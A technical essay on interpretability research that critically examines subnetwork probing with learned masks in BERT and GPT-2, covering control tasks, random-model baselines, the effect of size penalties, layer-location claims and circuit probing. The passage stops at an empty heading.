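The capacities of a mask and a classifier could be measured directly. Pimentel and colleagues argue that complexity measures based on a probe's parameters can only compare probes of the same family, which a mask and an MLP probe are not. They propose training the probe on shuffled labels and checking how many it can memorize, which works for any kind of probe. Voita and Titov's online code would also work, since it depends on the probe's predictions and not on its parameters, and so would Hewitt and Liang's random-tag control task.

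No published study appears to have run any of these tests on a learned mask. The closest evidence comes from *Probing via Prompting*, which tests a probe that, like a mask, works inside the model. The probe is a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the sentence, trained to make a frozen GPT-2 name the right tag. The part-of-speech results, in percent, were as follows.

| Probe | Real tags, pretrained GPT-2 | Random tags, pretrained GPT-2 | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 |
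|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 |

The prefix learned almost nothing on the untrained model, where always guessing the most common tag scores 12.58%. On the pretrained model, it memorized random tags better than either classifier. The prefix therefore appears to learn the least by itself under one control and the most under the other. *Probing via Prompting* suggests that a probe interlocked with the model's layers can steer a trained model to do many things but is hindered by the noise in an untrained one. If this explanation is right, it probably applies to masks too, since they also change how the layers compute. A mask can't add new vectors as a prefix does, so it might do worse on random tags. But subnetwork probing has passed only the untrained-model test, which the prefix also passes easily.

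Control tasks remain in use for classifier probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains control probes on two kinds of scrambled labels, designed to account for the fact that a probe could exploit a hidden state's position. Recent work on masks uses other criteria. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) learns masks over GPT-2's blocks, attention heads and neurons, and compares them on how much they remove and how closely the remaining network matches the full model. DiscoGP, described in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), also trains the mask so that the removed parts do badly on the task by themselves. Meeting these criteria shows that a subnetwork is small and sufficient, and in DiscoGP's case that the rest can't do the task, but a mask that had taught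 the network the task could also meet all of them.

The control task would take little compute to run on BERT. A researcher would give each word a random tag, train a neuron mask and head on those tags, and compare their accuracy with that of the head alone and that of the MLP probe. A linear head can already memorize many random tags from a pretrained model, as the table shows, so only the improvement over the head alone would be evidence that the mask adds capacity to memorize.

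## What happens when the probed model is untrained?

Cao and colleagues tested their mask on untrained models, a check that Zhang and Bowman had used on recurrent networks, but did not train it to predict random tags. They trained the neuron mask and the full-rank MLP probe on pretrained BERT and on two randomized copies of it, and fine-tuned all three models for reference. By their standard, an ideal probe scores high on the pretrained model and low on the copies.

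### Two ways to reset BERT

The "reset encoder" copy of BERT keeps the pretrained word embeddings but has random weights in all twelve layers. This removes what BERT learned about how words affect one another. The random attention blocks still mix information between positions, so the final vector for "book" still depends on the words around it.

Because the blocks only add to the residual stream, the final vector for "book" still contains its embedding, mixed with random contributions. Pretraining gives similar embeddings to words with similar uses, so a classifier can learn that "book" is usually a noun, though it can't reliably tell that "book" is a verb in "they book a table". Knowing the usual tag is enough for most words, and Cao and colleagues expected probes to still do well after this reset on tasks that depend mainly on word type, such as tagging. With the encoder reset, every tagging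 score they report, across methods and settings, lies between 86.1% and 87.5%. Pimentel and colleagues' lookup table scored about the same, so these scores probably reflect little besides word identity.

The other copy, "reset all", has random embeddings too. Each word still has its own fixed vector, so a probe can learn the tags of words that occur often in the training data. But a rare word's vector no longer resembles those of common words used in similar ways. The probe's performance on this copy comes from the architecture, the labelled sentences and the probe's own training.

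The scores are accuracy for tagging, labelled attachment score for parsing and F1 for named entities.

| Task | Method | Pretrained | Encoder reset | All reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Neuron mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| | MLP probe | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Parsing | Neuron mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| | MLP probe | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
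| | Fine-tuning | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
| Entities | Neuron mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| | MLP probe | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |
| | Fine-tuning | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

Fine-tuning a fully reset BERT, which amounts to training it from scratch on the labelled sentences, reaches 74.48 on parsing. So a model can learn a good deal of parsing from these sentences alone, but neither probe learns most of it.

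### Does the mask learn less on its own?

Cao and colleagues claim in their abstract that the subnetwork probe has "lower accuracy on random models" than the MLP probe, and is therefore worse at learning on its own. Their table shows lower accuracy in three of six comparisons. With the whole model reset, the subnetwork probe scores 22 points below the MLP probe on entities and 3 points below on parsing. With only the encoder reset, it scores 1.3 points below on entities and 0.2 points above on parsing. On tagging, it scores higher than the MLP probe in both cases. In the body of the paper, they limit the claim to parsing and entities, where they call the subnetwork probe's accuracy "much lower", but that description fits only the fully reset model on entities. They report one score per cell and no spread across runs, so differences of about a point mean little.

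The entity result arises because a probe has to memorize names one by one when the embeddings are random. Names are numerous and mostly rare, and nothing about a rare name's random vector marks it as a name. The MLP probe has more than a million weights for memorizing them, while the mask has only its choice of random columns and a small linear head.

In all six comparisons, the drop in score from the pretrained model to the reset one is larger for the mask than for the MLP probe. The last column below gives the part of this difference that comes from the mask scoring lower than the probe on the reset model, and it is negative where the mask scored higher. The rest comes from the mask scoring higher than the probe on pretrained BERT.

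| Task and reset | Mask's drop | MLP probe's drop | Difference | Part due to the reset model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, encoder | 5.86 | 3.72 | 2.14 | −1.00 |
| Tagging, all | 21.86 | 21.09 | 0.77 | −2.37 |
| Parsing, encoder | 32.55 | 22.56 | 9.99 | −0.22 |
| Parsing, all | 47.02 | 33.84 | 13.18 | 2.97 |
| Entities, encoder | 19.85 | 15.45 | 4.40 | 1.26 |
| Entities, all | 57.11 | 31.55 | 25.56 | 22.42 |

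In five of the six rows, most or all of the mask's advantage comes from pretrained BERT. Getting more out of a trained model is a merit if the aim is to find what the model contains, but a method that taught the model the task would also get more out of a trained model. Fine-tuning, which changes all of BERT's weights, is an example. On tagging with the encoder reset, it drops by 9.22 points, more than either probe, and has the lowest score of the three on the reset model. By that comparison alone, fine-tuning would be the best probe. On parsing, it drops by only 10.83 points, so there the comparison does show that fine-tuning learns the task.

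### What the size penalty does

The results above use a maximum penalty λ of 1. Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment with three stronger penalties.

| Task | Model | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 25 | λ = 125 | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Pretrained | 93.39 | 92.41 | 90.66 | 84.86 | 90.25 |
| | Encoder reset | 87.53 | 87.20 | 86.23 | 86.10 | 86.53 |
| | All reset | 71.53 | 70.45 | 68.65 | 66.39 | 69.16 |
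| Parsing | Pretrained | 86.86 | 85.99 | 83.12 | 74.49 | 76.65 |
| | Encoder reset | 54.31 | 54.93 | 54.41 | 53.70 | 54.09 |
| | All reset | 39.84 | 43.36 | 41.43 | 43.07 | 42.81 |
| Entities | Pretrained | 87.94 | 84.48 | 72.26 | 50.67 | 84.80 |
| | Encoder reset | 68.09 | 65.18 | 57.82 | 57.56 | 69.35 |
| | All reset | 30.83 | 22.92 | 3.41 | 2.04 | 53.25 |

At λ = 25, the abstract's claim becomes true for tagging, with the mask scoring slightly higher than the MLP probe on the pretrained model and slightly lower on both reset copies. For parsing, the penalty makes the claim look weaker. The mask's score on the fully reset model moves between 39.84 and 43.36 with no clear trend, and the MLP probe's 42.81 is within that range, so the 3-point gap between them at λ = 1 may be noise.

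Under the strongest penalty, BERT with random layers outscores pretrained BERT, by 57.56 to 50.67 on entities and by 86.10 to 84.86 on tagging. If these scores measured knowledge, pretraining the layers would have made BERT worse at recognizing names, which makes no sense. A mask that removed every column would leave both models passing the same pretrained embeddings to the head, apart from small differences in bias terms and normalization, so a good search should never do much worse on the pretrained model than on the one with random layers. The penalty probably removed columns that the pretrained layers depended on and left others whose output interfered. Removing columns from random layers does less harm because those layers contribute little. On tagging, the score with random layers falls by 1.4 points between the weakest penalty and the strongest, while the pretrained model's falls by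 8.5.

Cao and colleagues attribute the failure to too much sparsity and say that at the other penalties the mask is consistently more selective than the MLP probe, meaning that it better separates pretrained from reset models. This is true in 17 of 18 comparisons, the exception being entities with the encoder reset at λ = 25, where the mask drops by 14.44 points and the MLP probe by 15.45. A researcher who reports only one penalty could therefore get a favourable or an unfavourable control result from the same method, and a low score for a property at a strong penalty may be due more to the search than to the model.

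### Why a mask can work on random weights

The counting argument in the previous section explains why a large random network is likely to contain a subnetwork that is good at a task. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* also gives a way to find one. The method, edge-popup, gives each weight a score and keeps the weights with the highest scores in each layer, say the top 30%. It leaves every weight at its random value, including those in the first and last layers, and trains only the scores. For the weight *w* that connects unit *u* to unit *v*, the update is

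*s* ← *s* − α (∂*L*/∂*I*ᵥ) *Z*ᵤ*w*

where *Z*ᵤ is the output of *u*, *I*ᵥ is the input of *v*, *L* is the loss and α is the learning rate. The product *Z*ᵤ*w* is what the connection would contribute to *v*. If that contribution would push *v*'s input in the direction that lowers the loss, the score rises. A weight that is currently off can gain score in this way and return. When one weight replaces another, the loss on the current batch goes down, provided that the loss is smooth enough and the rest of the subnetwork stays fixed.

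On ImageNet, the method found a subnetwork with 30% of the weights of a random Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier, that reached 73.3% accuracy. This matches a trained ResNet-34 of about the same size, while a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%. In smaller experiments, accuracy was best when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, probably because the number of possible subnetworks is largest when half the weights are kept. Wider networks did better even with the same number of kept weights, since the mask had more weights to choose from. This complicates the random-model control, because the same probe may score higher on an untrained model merely because the model is larger.

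The theory in the previous section implies that masks over whole hidden units should do much worse on random networks than masks over single weights. Malach and colleagues add that whole-unit masks can't approximate even a single ReLU neuron unless the number of units or the size of the weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The BERT results are consistent with this, though a column mask removes less than a whole hidden unit. On the fully reset model, the neuron mask scores 40 on parsing, while training the weights scores 74. But Cao and colleagues report reset scores only for neuron masks, so their control doesn't test masks over single weights. The theory and the ImageNet result both suggest that those masks would score much higher on random networks.

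How useful random weights are also depends on their distribution. On a random ResNet-50, edge-popup reached 61.7% with normally distributed weights and 68.6% when all weights in a layer had the same size and random signs. Cao and colleagues do not say which distribution they used for the resets. Pretrained embeddings help too. The masked random transformers of Shen and colleagues translated considerably better with them than with random embeddings, and every probe of BERT does better when only the encoder is reset than when the embeddings are reset as well.

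### Other tools on random transformers

Since 2025, several groups have applied the same control to newer interpretability methods, and some fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. Because they deliberately did not correct for the many locations they tested, the standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons* reproduces the effect with 300 film-review sentences and a BERT with random weights. Some directions in the model's activations correlate with whether a review is positive, and a simple probe predicts the sentiment with "nontrivial" accuracy.

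Correcting for the number of tests should remove those weak correlations. In harder cases, a result is far above chance but no better than the same analysis gives on a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes using the random network as the null hypothesis of a statistical test, and reports that for classifier probes this removes some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects much smaller. This test needs the spread of scores over many random networks, but Cao and colleagues give only one score for each kind of reset.

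*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one recognizable concept. Researchers commonly evaluate a latent by having a language model explain when it is active, then checking how well a language model can use that explanation to pick out the words that activate it. Heap and colleagues ran this procedure on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomized versions with and without the original embeddings, which correspond closely to the two resets of BERT. In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. The difference was larger in the smallest models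 than in the largest.

Heap and colleagues also included a version that drew a new random embedding every time a word occurred, so a word no longer had a consistent vector. Its scores were close to chance. The high scores on the other random models therefore seem to depend on word identity, as the tagging scores do in the reset BERT. Trained and random models did differ in how many words their latents respond to. In trained models, latents in later layers respond to a wider range of words, while in random models they mostly stay tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude only that the usual score can't show that sparse autoencoders find something in trained models, not that they find nothing.

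Sometimes the control shows a clearer difference between trained and untrained models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for interpretable features in the raw dimensions of a transformer's activations, without training a probe. Its discovery score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.80 on trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 on a random copy, 0.76 and 0.60 on Gemma 3-4B, and 0.84 and 0.68 on Mistral 7B. None of 175 candidate features passed the threshold of 0.75 on the random Qwen or Gemma, but 11 did on the random Mistral. The paper attributes the random models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between word embeddings that pass through the random layers, and suggests that the random Mistral scores higher because its vocabulary is smaller. All three comparisons use a single random seed.

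For masks, the most instructive case is causal abstraction, because the capacity of the tool decides the outcome. The method tests whether a network implements a hypothesized algorithm. Given "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to", the algorithm might work out whether the first or the second name is repeated, and then answer with the other one. A researcher trains an alignment map, an invertible function of the activations, to locate the part that supposedly encodes which name is repeated. The researcher then moves that part from one sentence to another and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task.

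In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, non-linear maps reached 100% on this test in randomly initialized Pythia models, which can't do the task at all. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. The method therefore passes the random-model control with a linear map but fails it with a non-linear one. It fails even though it intervenes on the network and measures the effect on its output, which researchers often regard as stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues note that their proof relies on extreme overfitting and doesn't guarantee that one can learn such a map from limited data. Still, the result is a reason to repeat the control whenever the mask changes, for example from columns to single weights, instead of relying on a result from a coarser mask.

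Another control is to randomize the tool instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest on real activations from Gemma and Llama models. These partly random autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's behaviour. The equivalent for subnetwork probing would be to keep a random set of BERT's columns, as many as the learned mask keeps, and train only the head. Cao and colleagues don't report this test. Circuit-probing studies do compare against random subnetworks, but in ablation experiments.

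### What a low score on a random model leaves open

If a probe scores much lower on a random model than on a pretrained one, the architecture, the labels and the probe alone can't explain its success. On parsing, the neuron mask scores 54 with random layers and 87 with pretrained ones, so the pretrained layers must supply something that parsing needs. The encoder reset also shows that word embeddings don't account for the whole score. Researchers who use masks to look for compositional subroutines run untrained models for the same reason.

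The drop doesn't show that the pretrained layers already parse, because a random network lacks general features as well as any parsing ability. The pretrained layers might supply only general features, such as which words are near each other and which tend to occur together, which the mask and the biaffine head learn to combine into a parser by training on the labelled sentences. Similarly, testing a random network would not show whether the mask in Mallya and colleagues' car classifier had taught the pretrained network to tell the cars apart. A random network may also fail just because its activations are noisy, as *Probing via Prompting* suggests for its prefixes.

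A better comparison for this purpose is a model that has the general features but not the ability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with a random network "a low bar" and lists alternatives, including networks with only some blocks randomized and partly trained checkpoints. For example, the 410-million-weight Pythia model starts to get the names right at around training step 3,000, but the most complex alignment map that Sutter and colleagues tried fits the algorithm nearly perfectly at every earlier checkpoint they tested. A mask that found a parser in BERT before BERT's predictions were at all sensitive to syntax would be suspect for the same reason. For parsing, one could also pretrain BERT on sentences with shuffled words, so that it learned about words but had little chance to learn syntax.

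A high score on a random model is ambiguous too. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still does simple computation, such as preserving structure in its input, and that an autoencoder may describe this computation faithfully. Similarly, when BERT's encoder is reset, the mask scores 87.53 on part-of-speech tagging because the embeddings still contain part-of-speech information from pretraining. This score is a fault of the probe only if the researcher wants to attribute tagging to the encoder layers.

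Even if a probe scores high on the trained model and at chance on random ones, the subnetwork it finds may not be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem, since several parts of a network may each be sufficient for the same behaviour, in which case incompatible explanations fit equally well. Two runs of subnetwork probing could keep different columns of BERT and reach the same parsing score. Both would pass the control, yet they could locate the parsing in different layers.

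## Do the masks show where a linguistic property is held?

Cao and colleagues study where BERT handles each task by comparing how much of the attention blocks survives masking in each of the twelve layers. For each task, they use the strongest of four size penalties (λ = 1, 5, 25 or 125) that keeps the score within 10% of fine-tuning, so that as few weights as possible survive. In pretrained BERT, the surviving weights are lowest in the network for part-of-speech tagging, higher for parsing, and highest for entity recognition. When the encoder is reset, the surviving weights are spread evenly across the layers.

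The even spread is a useful control. A search might favour early layers because they affect all the later ones, or late layers because they are closest to the classification head. Either bias would probably appear in the random layers too, but neither does. The order therefore seems to depend on the pretrained weights.

### How the penalty affects the locations

Judging by the scores in the previous section, the 10% rule selects a penalty of λ = 25 for tagging and parsing but λ = 5 for entity recognition, where the score at λ = 25 falls to 72.26, against 93.68 for fine-tuning. With the weaker penalty, the entity mask probably kept more weights than the other two, so differences between its layers and theirs could come from the penalty as well as the task. All three tasks satisfy the rule at λ = 5, so the masks could have been compared at that penalty.

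The rule is also too lenient for tagging. Fine-tuning scores 95.69, so a mask passes at about 86.1, but a mask on BERT with random layers scores 87.53. A tagging mask could therefore pass without keeping anything the layers learned in pretraining, as long as the word embeddings reached the head. The selected mask scores 90.66, about 4 points more than the mask on random layers at the same penalty, so its location shows only where BERT gains those 4 points. Parsing and entity recognition don't have this problem, because no mask on random layers comes close to passing. For the same reason, the rule can't select a penalty for the masks on random layers in those two tasks, and Cao and colleagues don't say which one they used.

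The location analysis covers only the attention blocks, so the comparison could leave out a property computed in BERT's MLP blocks, which hold about two thirds of the weights in each layer.

### The order that classifiers find

Cao and colleagues present their result as a reproduction of an earlier one. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, compared BERT's layers with the sequence of steps in older language-processing software, which tagged words, then parsed the sentence, then worked out its meaning. They trained a series of classifiers for each task. The classifier for layer ℓ reads a weighted average of that layer and all the layers below it, so each one has access to one more layer than the last. The gain from layer ℓ is Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ − 1), and the "expected layer" of a task is

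Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed from layer 1 upwards.

If the score rises by 10 points at layer 1, by 2 points at layer 6 and nowhere else, the expected layer is (10 + 12)/12, or about 1.8. They computed a second measure, the centre of gravity, from the averaging weights that the classifier for the whole model learns.

In the 24-layer BERT-large, part-of-speech tags came earliest, followed by constituents (phrases such as noun phrases), dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order didn't hold for every sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled "toronto" as a place, and changed the label to organization only after identifying it as the thing being smoked.

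The two methods agree even though they measure different things. An expected layer reflects how early a classifier can read the answer, while a mask shows which weights the last layer's output depends on. Because the residual stream carries information forward, a mask can remove most of the later blocks once the stream contains the answer, so both methods should place an easy task in the early layers.

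The mask results and those of Tenney and colleagues agree least on entities. Tenney and colleagues list entity recognition after parsing in their abstract, but leave it out of the consistent order in their results. Their classifiers labelled many entities correctly from layer 1, then improved slowly through the later layers. The masks place entities clearly third, but the classifier results contain little evidence of a distinct position for the masks to reproduce.

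### Challenges to the order

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, repeated the measurement on BERT-base with seven tasks and got similar results, but they dispute the interpretation. A named entity is usually a few tokens long, while the two words in a dependency may be far apart, and for several tasks the expected layer rises with the length of text involved. When they compared examples of similar length, BERT always handled dependencies in lower layers than entities. When they compared only distant dependencies (9 tokens or more) with short entities (3 to 5 tokens), the order reversed.

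Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven tasks by varying the lengths separately for each task, so length doesn't explain everything. Their controlled comparison of dependencies and entities also agrees with that of Cao and colleagues. But Cao and colleagues took their parsing and entity examples from different datasets and didn't control for length either.

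Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, object to the statistics behind the claim that BERT's layers follow the classical pipeline. The expected layers correlate strongly with the traditional order (*r* = 0.93), but the centres of gravity correlate only weakly (*r* = 0.32, *p* = 0.44). The score gain peaks within the first four layers for every task, and in the first layer for six of the eight. They also consider averaging layer numbers a fallacy, because the numbers give an order, not a distance. They conclude that the evidence is "at best, inconclusive" and fits equally well with syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers.

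Niu and colleagues then built a probe that learns separately for each sentence which layers to read. On ten tasks, it read lower layers for surface properties such as sentence length, but its choices didn't separate syntactic from semantic tasks. The layers also varied with the random seed. On a task about swapped neighbouring words, the layer it relied on most varied across sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers for one seed and 0.78 for another. Cao and colleagues report one set of locations per task, so we don't know how much theirs would vary.

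### Replacing the classifier with a prompt

*Probing via Prompting* comes closest to testing whether masks on another model give the same order. Its probe is a prefix that makes a frozen GPT-2 output the right label. To label the entity in "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the model receives the sentence, a separator, the word "Disney" and an end marker. Each possible label has a new symbol with a fixed random embedding, and the probe's answer is the symbol GPT-2 gives the highest probability as the next token.

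The prefix consists of trained key and value vectors that each attention block attends to as if they came from earlier words. It is 200 positions long for tasks about one stretch of text and 20 for tasks about two. A 200-position prefix contains about 3.7 million trained numbers, so the paper's term "model-free" means only that there is no separate classifier. The five tasks are part-of-speech tagging, whose scores appear above, and the four below. The table gives accuracy in percent.

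| Task | Prefix, pretrained | MLP probe, pretrained | Prefix, untrained | MLP probe, untrained | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constituents | 86.66 | 82.09 | 35.98 | 45.24 | 35.66 |
| Entities | 93.81 | 88.43 | 15.91 | 35.87 | 15.91 |
| Semantic roles | 85.46 | 84.13 | 33.36 | 53.05 | 33.36 |
| Coreference | 90.54 | 87.05 | 78.33 | 78.33 | 78.33 |

As with tagging, the prefix learned little more on the untrained model than which label is most common.

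To locate each property, the study trained the prefix together with a mask that always keeps 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, and averaged five runs with different seeds. From the lowest average layer to the highest, the order was semantic roles, coreference, constituents, entities and part of speech. Cao and colleagues had found part of speech lowest. An MLP probe trained on all the layers of the same GPT-2 also put part of speech lowest and put coreference highest, much as Tenney and colleagues had found in BERT.

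The study also ran a version with a linear classifier in place of the prefix, and this version is the nearest equivalent of subnetwork probing. It placed entities above tagging, as Cao and colleagues did, but the other three tasks below tagging. So even on the same model, the order of the tasks depends on whether the researcher attaches a prefix or a linear classifier. *Probing via Prompting* recommends using several probing methods before making claims about location.

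The budget of 96 heads may add to the disagreement. Keeping two thirds of the heads limits their average layer to between 4.5, if the mask fills the bottom eight layers, and 8.5, if it fills the top eight. An even spread gives 6.5. Because this range is narrow, small differences between runs could change the order of the tasks. A stricter budget would separate the tasks more clearly, if the probe still worked.

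### What removing the heads adds

*Probing via Prompting* also tested the 96 kept heads by removing them. The middle columns below give accuracy with only those 96 heads and with only the other 48. The last column shows how much GPT-2's next-word loss on Wikipedia text rises from its normal 3.42 when the 96 are removed.

| Property | 96 kept heads | Other 48 heads | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
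| Part of speech | 93.21 | 1.90 | 3.79 |
| Constituents | 84.61 | 7.66 | 3.75 |
| Entities | 90.00 | 4.50 | 4.22 |
| Semantic roles | 70.34 | 1.74 | 3.62 |
| Coreference | 85.50 | 58.14 | 3.97 |

The scores in the third column are far below the score from always guessing the most common label. A prefix can learn that label even on an untrained model, so this prefix was probably not retrained for the 48 heads. In that case, the test shows that the prefix depends on the heads it was trained with. The study interprets the low scores as a sign that the model has lost the ability to predict the property, but another prefix might still find the property in the other heads.

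The loss figures have a better control, which is the removal of 96 random heads. This raised the loss by 3.52, so most of the damage comes from losing two thirds of the heads, whichever ones they are. Removing the entity heads raised the loss by 0.70 more than removing random heads, and removing the semantic role heads raised it by only 0.10 more. This is some evidence that GPT-2 uses the entity heads when it predicts words, but the study doesn't report the spread across runs for these differences.

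### From "the mask kept it" to "the property is here"

Using a mask to infer where a property is held goes wrong in several ways. The argument is that the penalty removes every column the task can spare, so if many columns survive in layer 4, the task needs layer 4 and the property must be there.

Two searches on the same task may keep different parts of a network. Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2022), in *Data-Efficient Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks*, looked for the attention heads that a multilingual BERT needs to parse each of seven languages. They fine-tuned the model on a language, then repeatedly removed the 10% of heads with the lowest importance scores until parsing fell to 95% of its original level. The surviving heads changed with the random seed, so they ran the procedure four times and kept every head that survived at least once. Stricter rules, such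 as keeping only the heads that survived every time, gave worse parsing. These masks came from importance scores and a fine-tuned model, so a learned mask on a frozen BERT may be more stable. Repeating the search with several seeds and reporting how much the masks overlap would test this, but Cao and colleagues don't do so.

A layer that is empty on the map may still hold the property, because when two parts can do the same job, the penalty favours keeping only one.

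A weight can also survive masking without computing anything about the property. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", an early layer might work out that "keys" is plural, and a later attention head might copy that fact to the position just before "are". A mask trained to predict the verb has to keep the weights for both steps. It would also have to keep any column that keeps the vectors within a range that later layers can use. Circuit probing narrows the question by testing one block at a time for a specific variable, as in the work on agreement in GPT-2. However, a block that copies a variable can still look like one that computes it.

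### Larger models

No study since 2025 appears to have used learned masks to locate syntax in a language model with billions of weights, but work with other tools bears on the same inference. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates how much each number in the output of the attention and MLP blocks affects the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, then selects the top 1% of these units. The units selected for grammars with nested structure were largely distinct from those selected for grammars based only on word position. Selecting a fixed 1% avoids the problem of a different penalty for each task, but ranking units by estimated effect doesn't test whether the selected units can do the task by themselves, as a learned mask does.

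*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tests more models, including seven with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. It mainly uses BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 phenomena. It reports that different kinds of agreement share units, which suggests that at least some syntactic processing is localized in models much larger than BERT.

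Other work still supports the order of syntax before semantics. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) calls it the emerging consensus and partially confirms it with linear methods. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) goes beyond reading information from the layers by disrupting certain vectors in BERT, which it calls magnets. It finds that magnets in early layers matter more for a syntactic task and those in late layers more for a semantic one. This is better evidence for a rough order than a mask's location, but it rests on only three tasks, all in English.

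Finding syntax in a layer doesn't show that it matters to the model's behaviour. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared 32 open-weight models and found that how well a probe extracts syntax doesn't predict how well the model does on targeted grammar tests. Interventions on specific components are more informative. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) amplified three attention heads in the 1-billion-weight Pythia, chosen for their role in sentences like "what did Ann buy", where "what" is the object of a later verb. Accuracy on BLiMP's sentences of this kind improved or stayed the same. But the heads also seemed to help with other constructions, and the paper suggests that they may track hierarchical structure in general. A mask trained only on sentences like "what did Ann buy" would probably keep these heads,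 and a researcher who tested no other constructions could mistake them for a mechanism specific to such questions.

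## How does circuit probing look for a hypothesized variable?

Circuit probing trains a mask on one hypothesized step of a model's computation. A mask trained on the whole task would also keep weights that the task needs but that are unrelated to the property under study. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick; preprint 2023, Conference on Language Modeling 2024) introduced the method.

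The hypothesized variable might be the number of a sentence's subject (singular or plural), which GPT-2 needs to choose between "is" and "are". If a block computes this number at the word "cabinet", it should add one kind of vector to the residual stream there after "the keys to the cabinet" and another kind after "the key to the cabinet".

The block's full output may not show such a split, because the block does other things at the same position. Hidden layers often mix categories even in networks trained to tell them apart. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (Frosst, Papernot and Hinton, 2019) tracked this mixing in the last block of an image classifier during training. After an early drop, it rose in every layer except the final one, apparently because the lower layers were learning features that several classes share. Circuit probing therefore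 looks for a subset of a block's neurons whose output, taken alone, separates singular from plural subjects.

In their NeuroSurgeon library, Lepori and colleagues call any subset of weights or neurons a subnetwork and reserve "circuit" for one that performs some high-level function. Training a mask therefore always yields a subnetwork, but showing that the subnetwork is a circuit takes further tests.

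### Differences from subnetwork probing

Subnetwork probing masks all of BERT's layers together, while circuit probing masks one attention or MLP block at a time. Everything before that block is left intact, so the block gets its normal input. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, each with one attention block and one MLP block, so searching the whole model means training 24 masks and comparing them.

Circuit probing also has no classification head, which adds about 13,000 trained weights when subnetwork probing is used for tagging. According to the documentation of NeuroSurgeon, a library that implements both methods, a user who sets up a subnetwork probe has to give the number of classes so that the library can build a linear or MLP layer on top. The circuit probe has no such setting. It trains only the mask, which has at most 3,072 on-off choices for an attention block of GPT-2 Small. Those choices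 could still store 2,000 yes-or-no labels, one for each sentence that Lepori, Serre and Pavlick use to train a GPT-2 mask, so the mask has to be tested on sentences it was not trained on.

The labels also differ, because subnetwork probing trains on the answers to the task and circuit probing trains on the values of the hypothesized variable. For subject number, the two kinds of label are nearly the same, because the number determines the verb form. The difference is clearer in arithmetic. One of the small models in the circuit-probing experiments learns to compute *a*² − *b*² modulo 113, the remainder after dividing by 113. It could square both numbers and subtract, or it could compute (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*). Both calculations always give the same answer, so the answers can't show which one the model uses. A researcher can label the same inputs with *a*² in one search and with *a* + *b*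 in another, and see which variable some part of the model computes.

### One training step

Suppose a researcher probes the attention block of layer 6 with a batch of sentence beginnings, each labelled singular or plural. GPT-2 runs normally up to that block. The block then runs with each column of its weight matrices multiplied by a mask value, and the researcher records the vector it adds to the residual stream at the last token. The later layers don't run. A loss function measures how well the recorded vectors group by label, and the L0 penalty increases with the number of neurons kept. The Adam optimizer updates only the mask.

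The choice of token is part of the hypothesis. A search at "cabinet" can find neurons that bring the subject's number to the position where GPT-2 predicts the verb. It would miss neurons that compute the number of "keys" at "keys" itself, which require a separate search.

### The loss, worked on four vectors

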